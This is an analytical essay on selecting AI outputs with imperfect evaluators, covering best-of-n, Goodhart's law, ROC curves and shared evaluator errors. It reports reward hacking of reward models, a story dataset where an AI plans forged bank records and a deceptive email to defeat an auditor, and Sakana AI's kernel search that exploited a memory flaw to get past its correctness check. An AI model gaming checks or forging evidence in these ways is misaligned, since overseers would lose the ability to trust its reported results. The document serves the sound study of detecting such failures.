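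KL divergence does penalise outputs that the base model would practically never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The base model gave the highest-scoring sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the base model, for a tiny gain in average score. A fake that turns up once in a thousand samples has a log-probability of only −6.9, so KL divergence gives little protection against it.

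Other measures are more sensitive to large factors. Mroueh gives bounds for several, including the chi-squared divergence, which squares each outcome's relative change in probability before averaging over the base distribution. The chi-squared bound for best-of-n rises from 4.3 at n = 10 to 499 at n = 1,000, roughly in proportion to n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses coverage, the probability that a sample from the new distribution is at least M times as likely there as in the base distribution. For best-of-n, coverage is zero whenever M is greater than n.

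All of these measures compare the new distribution with the base distribution, which for a predictor may include behaviour that never occurs in reality. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a predictor trained on the actions of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify such actions with only a small increase in KL divergence. In their theoretical model, more training data hardly helps, because new simple situations keep arising.

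Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. Total variation distance adds up absolute changes in probability, so it treats a rise from one in a billion to 1% almost the same as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They recommend changing the base model instead, to one that asks for help when it is uncertain. Best-of-n has the same weakness, because it multiplies the predictor's own f by n, and an uncertain predictor may give probability to fakes that nobody would carry out.

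## When faked records outscore genuine ones

In the worst case for best-of-n, every fake outscores every genuine success. Usually the scores overlap, with some fakes scoring poorly and some genuine successes scoring very well. Stronger selection then raises the share of fakes among the selected samples only if fakes become more common relative to genuine successes as the score rises.

### Two overlapping distributions

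Suppose that 99.9% of samples have genuine records, whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% have faked records, whose scores have the same spread but a mean of 3. The table shows how many records in a million samples score above various thresholds. The last column repeats the calculation for genuine scores with a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Genuine records above it | Faked records above it | Fake share | Fake share if genuine scores spread twice as widely |
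|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 841 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1,349 | 500 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 32 | 159 | 83% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 23 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes 99.9% of the genuine records but only 81% of the fakes. Each extra point of score multiplies the odds that a record is fake by about 20, and above a score of 3.8 a record is more likely to be fake than genuine. About one sample in 5,300 scores above 4, so the best of several thousand samples is already in this range. Making the fakes ten times rarer raises the break-even score only from 3.8 to 4.6.

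If the genuine scores are spread twice as widely, the fakes still score 3 points more on average, but genuine scores thin out more slowly towards the top. The fake share never reaches 1%, and above a threshold of 8 it is under 0.001%. In that case, a user who selects more strictly gets better outcomes and fewer fakes.

If both genuine and faked records can reach the maximum score, for example by passing every test in a set, the share of fakes among records with that score is the same as a pass-or-fail filter would give.

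Whether faked records outscore genuine ones depends partly on what produces the fakes. Achieving better results gets steadily harder in a way that forging them does not, so forgeries could well dominate the top scores. But a forger who wants to be believed has a reason to copy an ordinary success instead of a spectacular one.

Suppose that a genuine record's score equals the value of its outcome, and that the outcome behind a fake is worth nothing. In the first case, a sample that scores exactly 2 is then worth 1.99 on average, one that scores 3 is worth 2.75, one that scores 4 is worth 1.42, and one that scores 5 is worth 0.13. The average value peaks at a score of about 3.1 and falls sharply at higher scores.

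### Noise and changes of regime

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a measure can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law needs only a measure that equals the goal plus random noise. A high score then usually reflects both a good outcome and luck, so the outcome tends to be worse than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.

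Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three alternatives that are all truly worth zero, each estimated with random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some simulated figures in the 2006 paper but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart.

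Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism". For normally distributed values and errors, both with mean zero, the adjustment is simple:

expected true value = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If the two variances are equal, the user should expect only half of any score to be real. A higher score still means a better expected outcome, so with errors of this kind, picking the top sample is not a mistake, even though the outcome will tend to fall short of the score.

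Extremal errors arise when the relationship between measure and goal differs at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The measure may have been fitted to ordinary cases with a simplification that fails at the extremes, or a different process may generate the extreme cases, which they call a change in regime. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

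The first case in the table is a change in regime, because genuine achievement produces most scores below 3.8 and forgery produces most scores above it. Shrinking every score by a fixed factor doesn't help, since the fakes stay at the top. A full Bayesian calculation would work, but the user would have to know how common fakes are and how they score. A test set of 1,000 random samples would contain one fake on average, too few to learn this from. *Embedded Agency* likewise describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. It adds that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart.

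The other two kinds of error, causal and adversarial, concern how a fake comes about. In one form of causal error, someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores or someone puts a screen in front of a camera. Adversarial errors come from an agent that has its own aims and knows which measure the user will select on.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of an agent that benefits from the user's selection. The user scores each world by the user's goal plus some irrelevant feature X. The agent favours worlds in which X and its own goal are both high or both low. It gains nothing on average across all these worlds, but the user selects high scores and so discards most of the worlds where both are low. The remaining worlds are good for the agent. A manipulator in a predicted world could benefit in the same way from samples that look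 harmless on average, as long as the ones the user keeps serve its purpose.

### Two theorems about high scores

Let a sample's score be V + X, where V is the value of its outcome and X is the error in the score. Kwa and colleagues ask what happens to the average V of the samples a user keeps if the user keeps only those scoring at least t, as t grows without limit. The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rarer as their size increases.

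The first theorem covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite average, and that very large values are much rarer for V than for X. It also requires a condition slightly stronger than heavy tails, which power laws and lognormal distributions satisfy. Under these assumptions, the average of V among the selected samples returns to what it was before selection.

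When a score is the sum of an outcome and an error, a very high score usually comes from only one of them being extreme. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme outcomes, a score of a million almost certainly contains an error of nearly a million and an ordinary outcome. As selection gets stricter, the average outcome first improves and then loses the whole improvement. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens demonstrate a similar pattern in *When More Selection is Worse*, using competing agents whose performance in each period is skill plus noise. The average skill of the agents who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking in their model.

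The second theorem covers light-tailed errors. It again assumes independence, and requires that the chance of an error exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of one exceeding t, approaches zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential ones do not, because their ratio stays constant. Under these conditions, if V has a finite average and no upper limit, the average outcome among selected samples grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

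Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. Faking violates it outright, because a fake's large error comes from the record hiding a bad outcome. In the example above, genuine records have no error, fakes have an error of about 3, and no distribution is heavy-tailed. The average outcome still falls towards zero at high scores.

Suppose forgers instead added about 3 points to the scores of a random 0.1% of records. As the score rises, the average outcome would dip where altered records start to outnumber unaltered ones, then climb again to about 3.5 at a score of 10. The second theorem protects the user here because records with good outcomes are as likely to receive the extra points as records with bad ones.

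A score can also mislead even if its errors average zero for every outcome. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the outcome V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outcomes between −1 and 1 get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other outcomes are scored exactly. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from an ordinary outcome with a large error than from a true 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. Kwa and colleagues say the average outcome approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because among outcomes with errors, those near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because the average doesn't grow without limit.

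In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They find that when the error is independent of the goal, the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and work through two cases.

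In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected outcome keeps rising with the threshold, however the two are correlated. But the correlation between score and outcome among the selected samples shrinks to zero. A user who checked a batch of top samples would find that the score barely predicted which ones had better outcomes, and could wrongly conclude that selection had stopped working.

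The second case is closer to faking. The goal is never negative, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Selecting for a high score drives the goal to zero, its worst possible value. With one error distribution, the average goal falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the threshold. With a lighter-tailed error, it falls faster, in proportion to 1/t². This reverses the usual advice that lighter tails are safer, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the dependence between goal and error can matter a great deal.

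A forgery that affects one sample in a thousand leaves most scores unchanged and adds a large error to a few bad outcomes. Goal and error are then not jointly normal, so the jointly normal case gives limited reassurance about faked records.

### Tail competition in best-of-n

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same reasoning to problems with checkable answers. A reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers to a problem. If each answer is correct with probability p, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. The user gets a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

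With normal scores, the highest of m draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log m) standard deviations, so the standard deviation matters more as m grows, while the contribution of the mean stays fixed. For large n, the group with the larger variance has the highest score, even if its mean is lower. If the variances are equal, the group with the higher mean has the highest score. Both cases appear in the table above, where the fakes win through their higher mean when the spreads are equal, and the genuine records win when their scores spread twice as widely.

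Organisation theorists had already found this effect. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model from 1991 in which firms compete for the best performance in an industry. With very many competitors, the top firm is likely to be the one with the highest variance, regardless of its average performance.

The start of the accuracy curve depends on different quantities from the end. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this happens when correct answers have the higher mean. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall. Yano and colleagues call the last pattern reward hacking. With normal scores, it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger variance.

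They estimate where the turn comes by setting the two expected maxima equal, which gives

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

n* is a rough scale for when the wrong answers catch up, and it can vary enormously. On GSM8K problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward model RAMO gave correct answers scores with a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers scores with a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. Putting these averages into the formula gives n* ≈ 22. With the same language model on the MATH problem set, the averages for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model give n* ≈ 25,000.

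Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair and six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger variance, which is the condition for eventual decline.

Overall accuracy did not decline, however. For the four reward models with full figures, it rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points between n = 32 and n = 8,192. The fall was in a subset of problems where reward hacking occurred. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on that subset dropped from 15.8% to 3.7%, while accuracy on all problems rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. A fall is expected in a subset selected for reward hacking, but these figures show how severe it can be even when overall accuracy improves.

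One reason for the difference may be that the turning point often lies beyond 8,192 samples. Another is that variance measures spread in both directions, while selection depends only on the upper end. On GSM8K, wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six reward models, so much of their extra variance came from very low scores, which are never selected. The scores also often fit a normal distribution poorly. In one set of tests with RAMO, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check for 47% of the score distributions of correct answers and only about 5% of those of wrong answers. The 70.8% figure is therefore better read as the share of cases that meet a condition derived for normal scores than as the share in which accuracy will fall.

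Even where selection works, an imperfect score makes results improve more slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. With a perfect checker, the chance of not getting a correct answer shrinks exponentially in n. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed reward scores, it shrinks only roughly as a power of n.

The same mathematics applies to faked records as to these evaluator errors, but the measured proportions do not. A reward model has learned to give wrong answers lower scores on average, whereas a forger may have designed a record to score well.

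### An early measured curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a user selects harder on an imperfect score. Collecting human ratings at this scale would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 comparisons between texts with it, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

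For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 3 nats, or about n = 54, the whole gain is lost at 12 nats, or about n = 440,000. Between those points, drawing more samples lowers quality, but the result is still better than a single random sample. Larger reward models had smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started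 from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of Goodhart effect, regressional and extremal. They interpret the initial gap between the small model's score and the gold score as regressional. Since independent normal noise cannot make true quality fall as the score rises, they expect extremal errors to explain most of the decline. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

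Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama were approximately normally distributed. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because texts with large errors have features that lower their score on the true objective. They leave open other possibilities, including that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

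We can learn little about faked records from this experiment, because a text that fooled the gold model would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues said they did not capture the gap between what raters label as good and what people actually want. As an example of that gap, they cited a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. They also thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for systems that can.

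### Evidence that is too good

If most of the highest-scoring records are fake, such a high score should make a user more suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how soon this happens when many observations all agree.

In the first example, archaeologists dig up a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory test detects a trace element found in British clay, but it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But some workshops added the element to their clay. Pots from these workshops make up 1% of finds, and half of them are British. They test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

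The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, up to about 95% after five. Further positive results lower the probability to about 62% after twenty, and eventually back towards 50%. An uncontaminated British pot would very rarely test positive twenty times in a row, because each test has a 30% chance of failing. A contaminated pot does so about 12% of the time, and its results give no evidence of where it was made.

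The same happens in police line-ups. Using rates from earlier experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and declines as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

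Many cameras in a vault could produce the same effect only if a fake passes each check more reliably than a genuine success does. In the pot example, each positive test multiplies the odds of contamination, relative to an ordinary British pot, by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If genuine successes passed each check 99% of the time and fakes always passed, the factor would be only 1.01, and twenty matching cameras would hardly be suspicious. Their agreement would still do almost nothing to distinguish genuine successes from fakes that fool every camera.

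Extra checks also cannot reduce the error rate below the chance that the whole checking system has failed. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a test for prime numbers that cryptographic software repeats many times. Each run wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 runs should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But they estimate a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance that, over a month, a memory error changes the program so that it accepts every number. That chance is vastly larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, and more runs don't reduce it.

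Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. They cite ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom every judge found guilty. In their model, the probability of guilt falls as the votes approach unanimity, so requiring at least one dissent makes a false conviction considerably less likely.

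A user who selects samples could do the same by discarding those that score above some limit. In the first case of the table, keeping every record that scores above 2 gives a fake share of 3.6%. Keeping only those between 2 and 3 reduces it to 1.6%, but loses 6% of the genuine records, including all the best ones. If genuine scores spread more widely than faked ones, the limit would discard the safest samples. A manipulator who knew about the limit could also produce records that score just below it.

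## Evaluators that accept false successes

The formula for the fake share assumes the evaluator makes no errors. Real evaluators, such as test suites, human raters and language-model judges, reject some genuine successes and accept some visible failures.

Two rates describe these errors. The true-positive rate, T, is the probability that the evaluator accepts a sample whose outcome is successful. The false-positive rate, F, is the probability that it accepts a sample whose outcome is not. If r is the probability that a random sample has a successful outcome, then

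share of false successes among accepted samples = (1 − r)F / (rT + (1 − r)F).

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of a successful outcome by T/F. If 1% of samples succeed, the odds start at 1 to 99. For nine in ten accepted samples to be genuine successes, T/F has to be about 900. Even an evaluator that accepts every genuine success must then accept no more than about one failure in 900.

In the earlier example, 100,000 samples included 1,000 genuine successes, 100 fakes and 98,900 visible failures. Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of the genuine successes, all of the fakes and 2% of the visible failures. It accepts 3,028 samples, of which 69% are false successes, mostly visible failures. If it accepted only 0.1% of the visible failures, the share of false successes would drop to 17%. If it rejected every visible failure, the share would still be 9.5%, because it would still accept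 the fakes.

Drawing more samples does not remove this limit, just as it does not with an error-free evaluator. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives an example of selection often missing correct answers that are among the samples. On a set of problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually wrote at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

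### Strict thresholds and the ROC curve

Many evaluators give each sample a score, and the user sets the threshold for accepting a sample. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. Plotting T against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the origin, where nothing is accepted, to the top right corner, where everything is.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, this curve and r determine the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-n. For a filter, accuracy depends on T/F, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. As the threshold gets stricter, the point slides towards the origin, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0). The accuracy of accepted samples then approaches

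r × T′(0) / (r × T′(0) + 1 − r).

With r = 1%, the limit is 9% for a slope of 10 at the origin, 50% for a slope of 100, and 91% for a slope of 1,000. If some threshold accepts a few genuine successes and no failures, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy can reach 100%.

As n grows, best-of-n approaches the same limits. With only two samples, though, the curve affects accuracy only through the area under it, A, which equals the probability that a random genuine success outscores a random failure. Going from one sample to the best of two raises accuracy by r(1 − r)(2A − 1).

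The area under the ROC curve can be almost perfect while the slope at the origin is zero, as in the worst case for best-of-n, where the fakes outscored everything else. Fakes made up about one in a thousand of the failures there, so the curve runs flat along the bottom for the first thousandth of its width and then rises straight to the top. It would look perfect on a plot, and its area is 0.999. Yet accuracy peaks at 72%, at around n = 240, and then falls as the selected sample is more often a fake.

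Dorner and colleagues prove that this kind of decline cannot happen if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. More samples then never make best-of-n less accurate, and a filter is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws.

Results from light selection are a poor guide to strict selection, because lax thresholds use the top right of the curve and strict ones use the bottom left. Dorner and colleagues show for best-of-n that if a score's accuracy would level off below 100%, then for any n there are other scores that give practically the same accuracy up to n, but whose accuracy eventually goes to zero or to 100%. Steady improvement up to best-of-10 therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy at best-of-10,000.

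They tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models, using some to answer mathematics questions and others to score the answers from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical with different evaluators up to n = 3, then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter evaluator performed equally well with few samples but differed with more. The formulas closely predicted accuracy on single questions. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the researchers estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 answers they used to simulate selection.

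### Resampling code against incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier found the same ceiling in programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, they asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed its tests. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the evaluator and much larger test suites to judge whether programs were correct. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

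One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned each number into an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed a larger suite that included decimals.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suite. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited computing power.

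Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false success. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though they treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all.

A limit on attempts makes sense because tasks differ in difficulty. On any one task, the ratio of genuine to false successes is the same at every attempt. But a model solves the easy tasks quickly, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where false successes are more common. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept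 every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. With these numbers, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Among those first accepted on the second attempt, 42% are wrong, and on the third, 58%. If a false success does as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

As the number of attempts grew, the proportion of false successes rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain the difference.

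A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar measured F directly for 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they had mainly measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. That share can fall even while F rises. For example, if a weak model is right 20% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept all correct programs, then with Iyengar's two values of F, about 6% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, and about 3% of the strong model's.

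F therefore depends on the predictor as well as the evaluator, and a user has to measure it again when the predictor changes. Adjusting the threshold can help if the evaluator gives scores, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar set the thresholds to accept 90% of each Llama model's correct answers, only 9 did.

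### Seven flawed evaluators and an exact one

Measuring an evaluator's errors requires knowing the true outcomes, and users usually don't know them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute them. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A language model explains a decision by citing features, and the program acts as an exact evaluator by checking whether the model cited the ones that matter.

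The researchers made seven flawed versions of this evaluator and tested six of them on texts constructed for the purpose. They took pairs of explanations with different true scores and measured how often the flawed evaluator ranked the worse one higher, counting ties as half. They call this rate the selection error.

| What the flawed evaluator does | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 50.4% |
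| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 20.8% |
| Checks whether the important features are cited, and ignores extra ones | 13.2% |
| Misreads whether each feature was cited, 5% of the time | 4.3% |
| The same, 15% of the time | 14.3% |
| The same, 30% of the time | 30.8% |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3.0% or 4.8%, depending on the group |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 2.3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule |

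Checking only the decision is no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, because both can state the right decision. The second evaluator in the table doesn't detect padding. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites those three and five others still passes.

The third evaluator and the one that misreads 15% of features have similar selection errors. The misreadings are random, but the third evaluator always overlooks padding, so a search for high scores can exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues call an evaluator optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average. When they trained a model against the second evaluator, which is optimistic, the model's score from that evaluator reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the seventh flawed evaluator, a language model acting as judge, did not lower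 the true score.

A low selection error is reassuring only when selection is light. Like the area under a ROC curve, it averages over pairs of samples, so a rare fake with a very high score hardly affects it. The constructed texts also contain only the kinds of flaw the researchers thought to include.

### Errors that evaluators share

Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five evaluators each accept 90% of genuine successes and 10% of failures, and the user keeps only samples that all five accept. If their errors are independent, the user keeps 59% of genuine successes but only one in 100,000 failures, so T/F rises from 9 to about 59,000.

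Now suppose that 1% of failures are fakes that fool every evaluator. Each evaluator still accepts 10% of failures overall, and its other errors are still independent. T/F falls from about 68 with three evaluators to about 59 with five. The first few evaluators remove most of the ordinary failures but none of the fakes, so each additional evaluator mainly discards more genuine successes.

The vault programs built by Roger and colleagues show how much shared errors can matter. In the part of the training data where tampering can occur, the diamond is gone and all three measurements pass in 10% of programs. All three fail in 35%, and they disagree in another 15%, with each of the six possible patterns equally common. If we assume the diamond is gone whenever the measurements disagree, each measurement passes in 29% of the programs where it is gone. All three pass in 17% of those programs, compared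 with the 2.5% we would expect if the measurements were independent.

In the same data, if a user required only one measurement to pass, 30% of the accepted samples would be fake. Requiring all three to pass lowers this to 20%, whereas three independent measurements would lower it to about 4%. The proportions are artificial, so the calculation illustrates the effect of shared errors but not how common they are in practice.

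Another of their datasets consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor looks at the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions, and GPT-4 predicts what each check would find. One plan can defeat all three checks, even though they look independent. In one story, the AI plans a forged bank website, a deceptive email to the auditor and a network of invented transactions. Of the training stories, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake positives, so 45% of those that pass every check are fake.

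Training another evaluator on the measurements may not help. Roger and colleagues warn that it could learn to predict whether all the measurements will pass, and so repeat any errors in them. They tried to find fakes using what a model has learned about tampering. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did worse than a classifier trained on the true outcomes.

Language models acting as judges also share errors. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight. The observed share was a third.

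More votes help only if they raise the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. In Iyengar's analysis, each vote came from a randomly chosen judge. On the mathematics problems, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised acceptance of correct answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%. This changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points. The judges were the same in both cases, so a panel that works on one kind of problem may not work on another.

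### Checks inside and outside the sample

The worst shared errors occur when every check is part of the predicted record. In Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models*, three proof-checking programs and seven researchers vouch for "Alice". If a hostile Alice controlled the predicted world, she could have manipulated all ten, and their agreement would be no better evidence than a single forged report.

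If the user asks Alice for the proofs and runs a proof checker on a real computer, nothing in the predicted world can affect the result. A sound proof checker also has a false-positive rate of zero. It may reject some valid proofs, for instance by running out of time, but the user can make up for that by drawing more samples. The check shows only that the proofs are valid. A hostile Alice could also supply valid proofs, so the user shouldn't place the same trust in her unchecked advice.

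Jermyn's post applies the same idea to an AI safety textbook that the predictor writes as if in the year 4000. In the prompt, people in that world build proof-checking machines under strict supervision, and independent researchers confirm the textbook. These checks all happen inside the sample. Jermyn also suggests that the user check the textbook from outside the sample, by comparing several versions generated from slightly different scenarios and by running the proofs through checkers built in the real world.

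Comparing versions would expose mistakes that differ between them. But every version comes from the same predictor. If the predictor makes the same mistake in each scenario, or predicts that a similar manipulator is behind each textbook, the versions could agree and all be wrong, which is a weakness the proof checker does not have.

### A search that exploited its own tests

A check in the real world can also fail if the sample can interfere with it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI described a system for writing fast CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). Language models translated an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel. The system ran the kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's. It then repeatedly asked several models for improved versions,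 discarded those that failed the correctness check, and measured the speed of the rest. The next request included up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

The search therefore combined a pass-or-fail filter with a ranking by speed. Lange and colleagues reported that the system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. They reported speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations. They also released a dataset of more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

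Some of the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer were false successes. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, said it had made its evaluation code more robust, and promised to revise the paper.

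The correctness check ran on real hardware, but the kernels could affect the code checking them. Ranking by speed made this worse, because a kernel that skips part of the work can easily be faster than one that does all of it. Any such kernel that gets past the correctness check is therefore likely to rank near the top. A check that wrongly accepts very few kernels overall can still be wrong about many of the fastest ones, which is the problem of a ROC curve that is flat near the origin.

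Lange, Sun and colleagues later ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times over PyTorch (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). They found that most of this speedup came from loopholes in the benchmark. Some kernels that passed its checks showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers excluded every task with a known flaw, the average fell to 1.49 times. The system did find faster kernels, but about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared with the flawed tasks.

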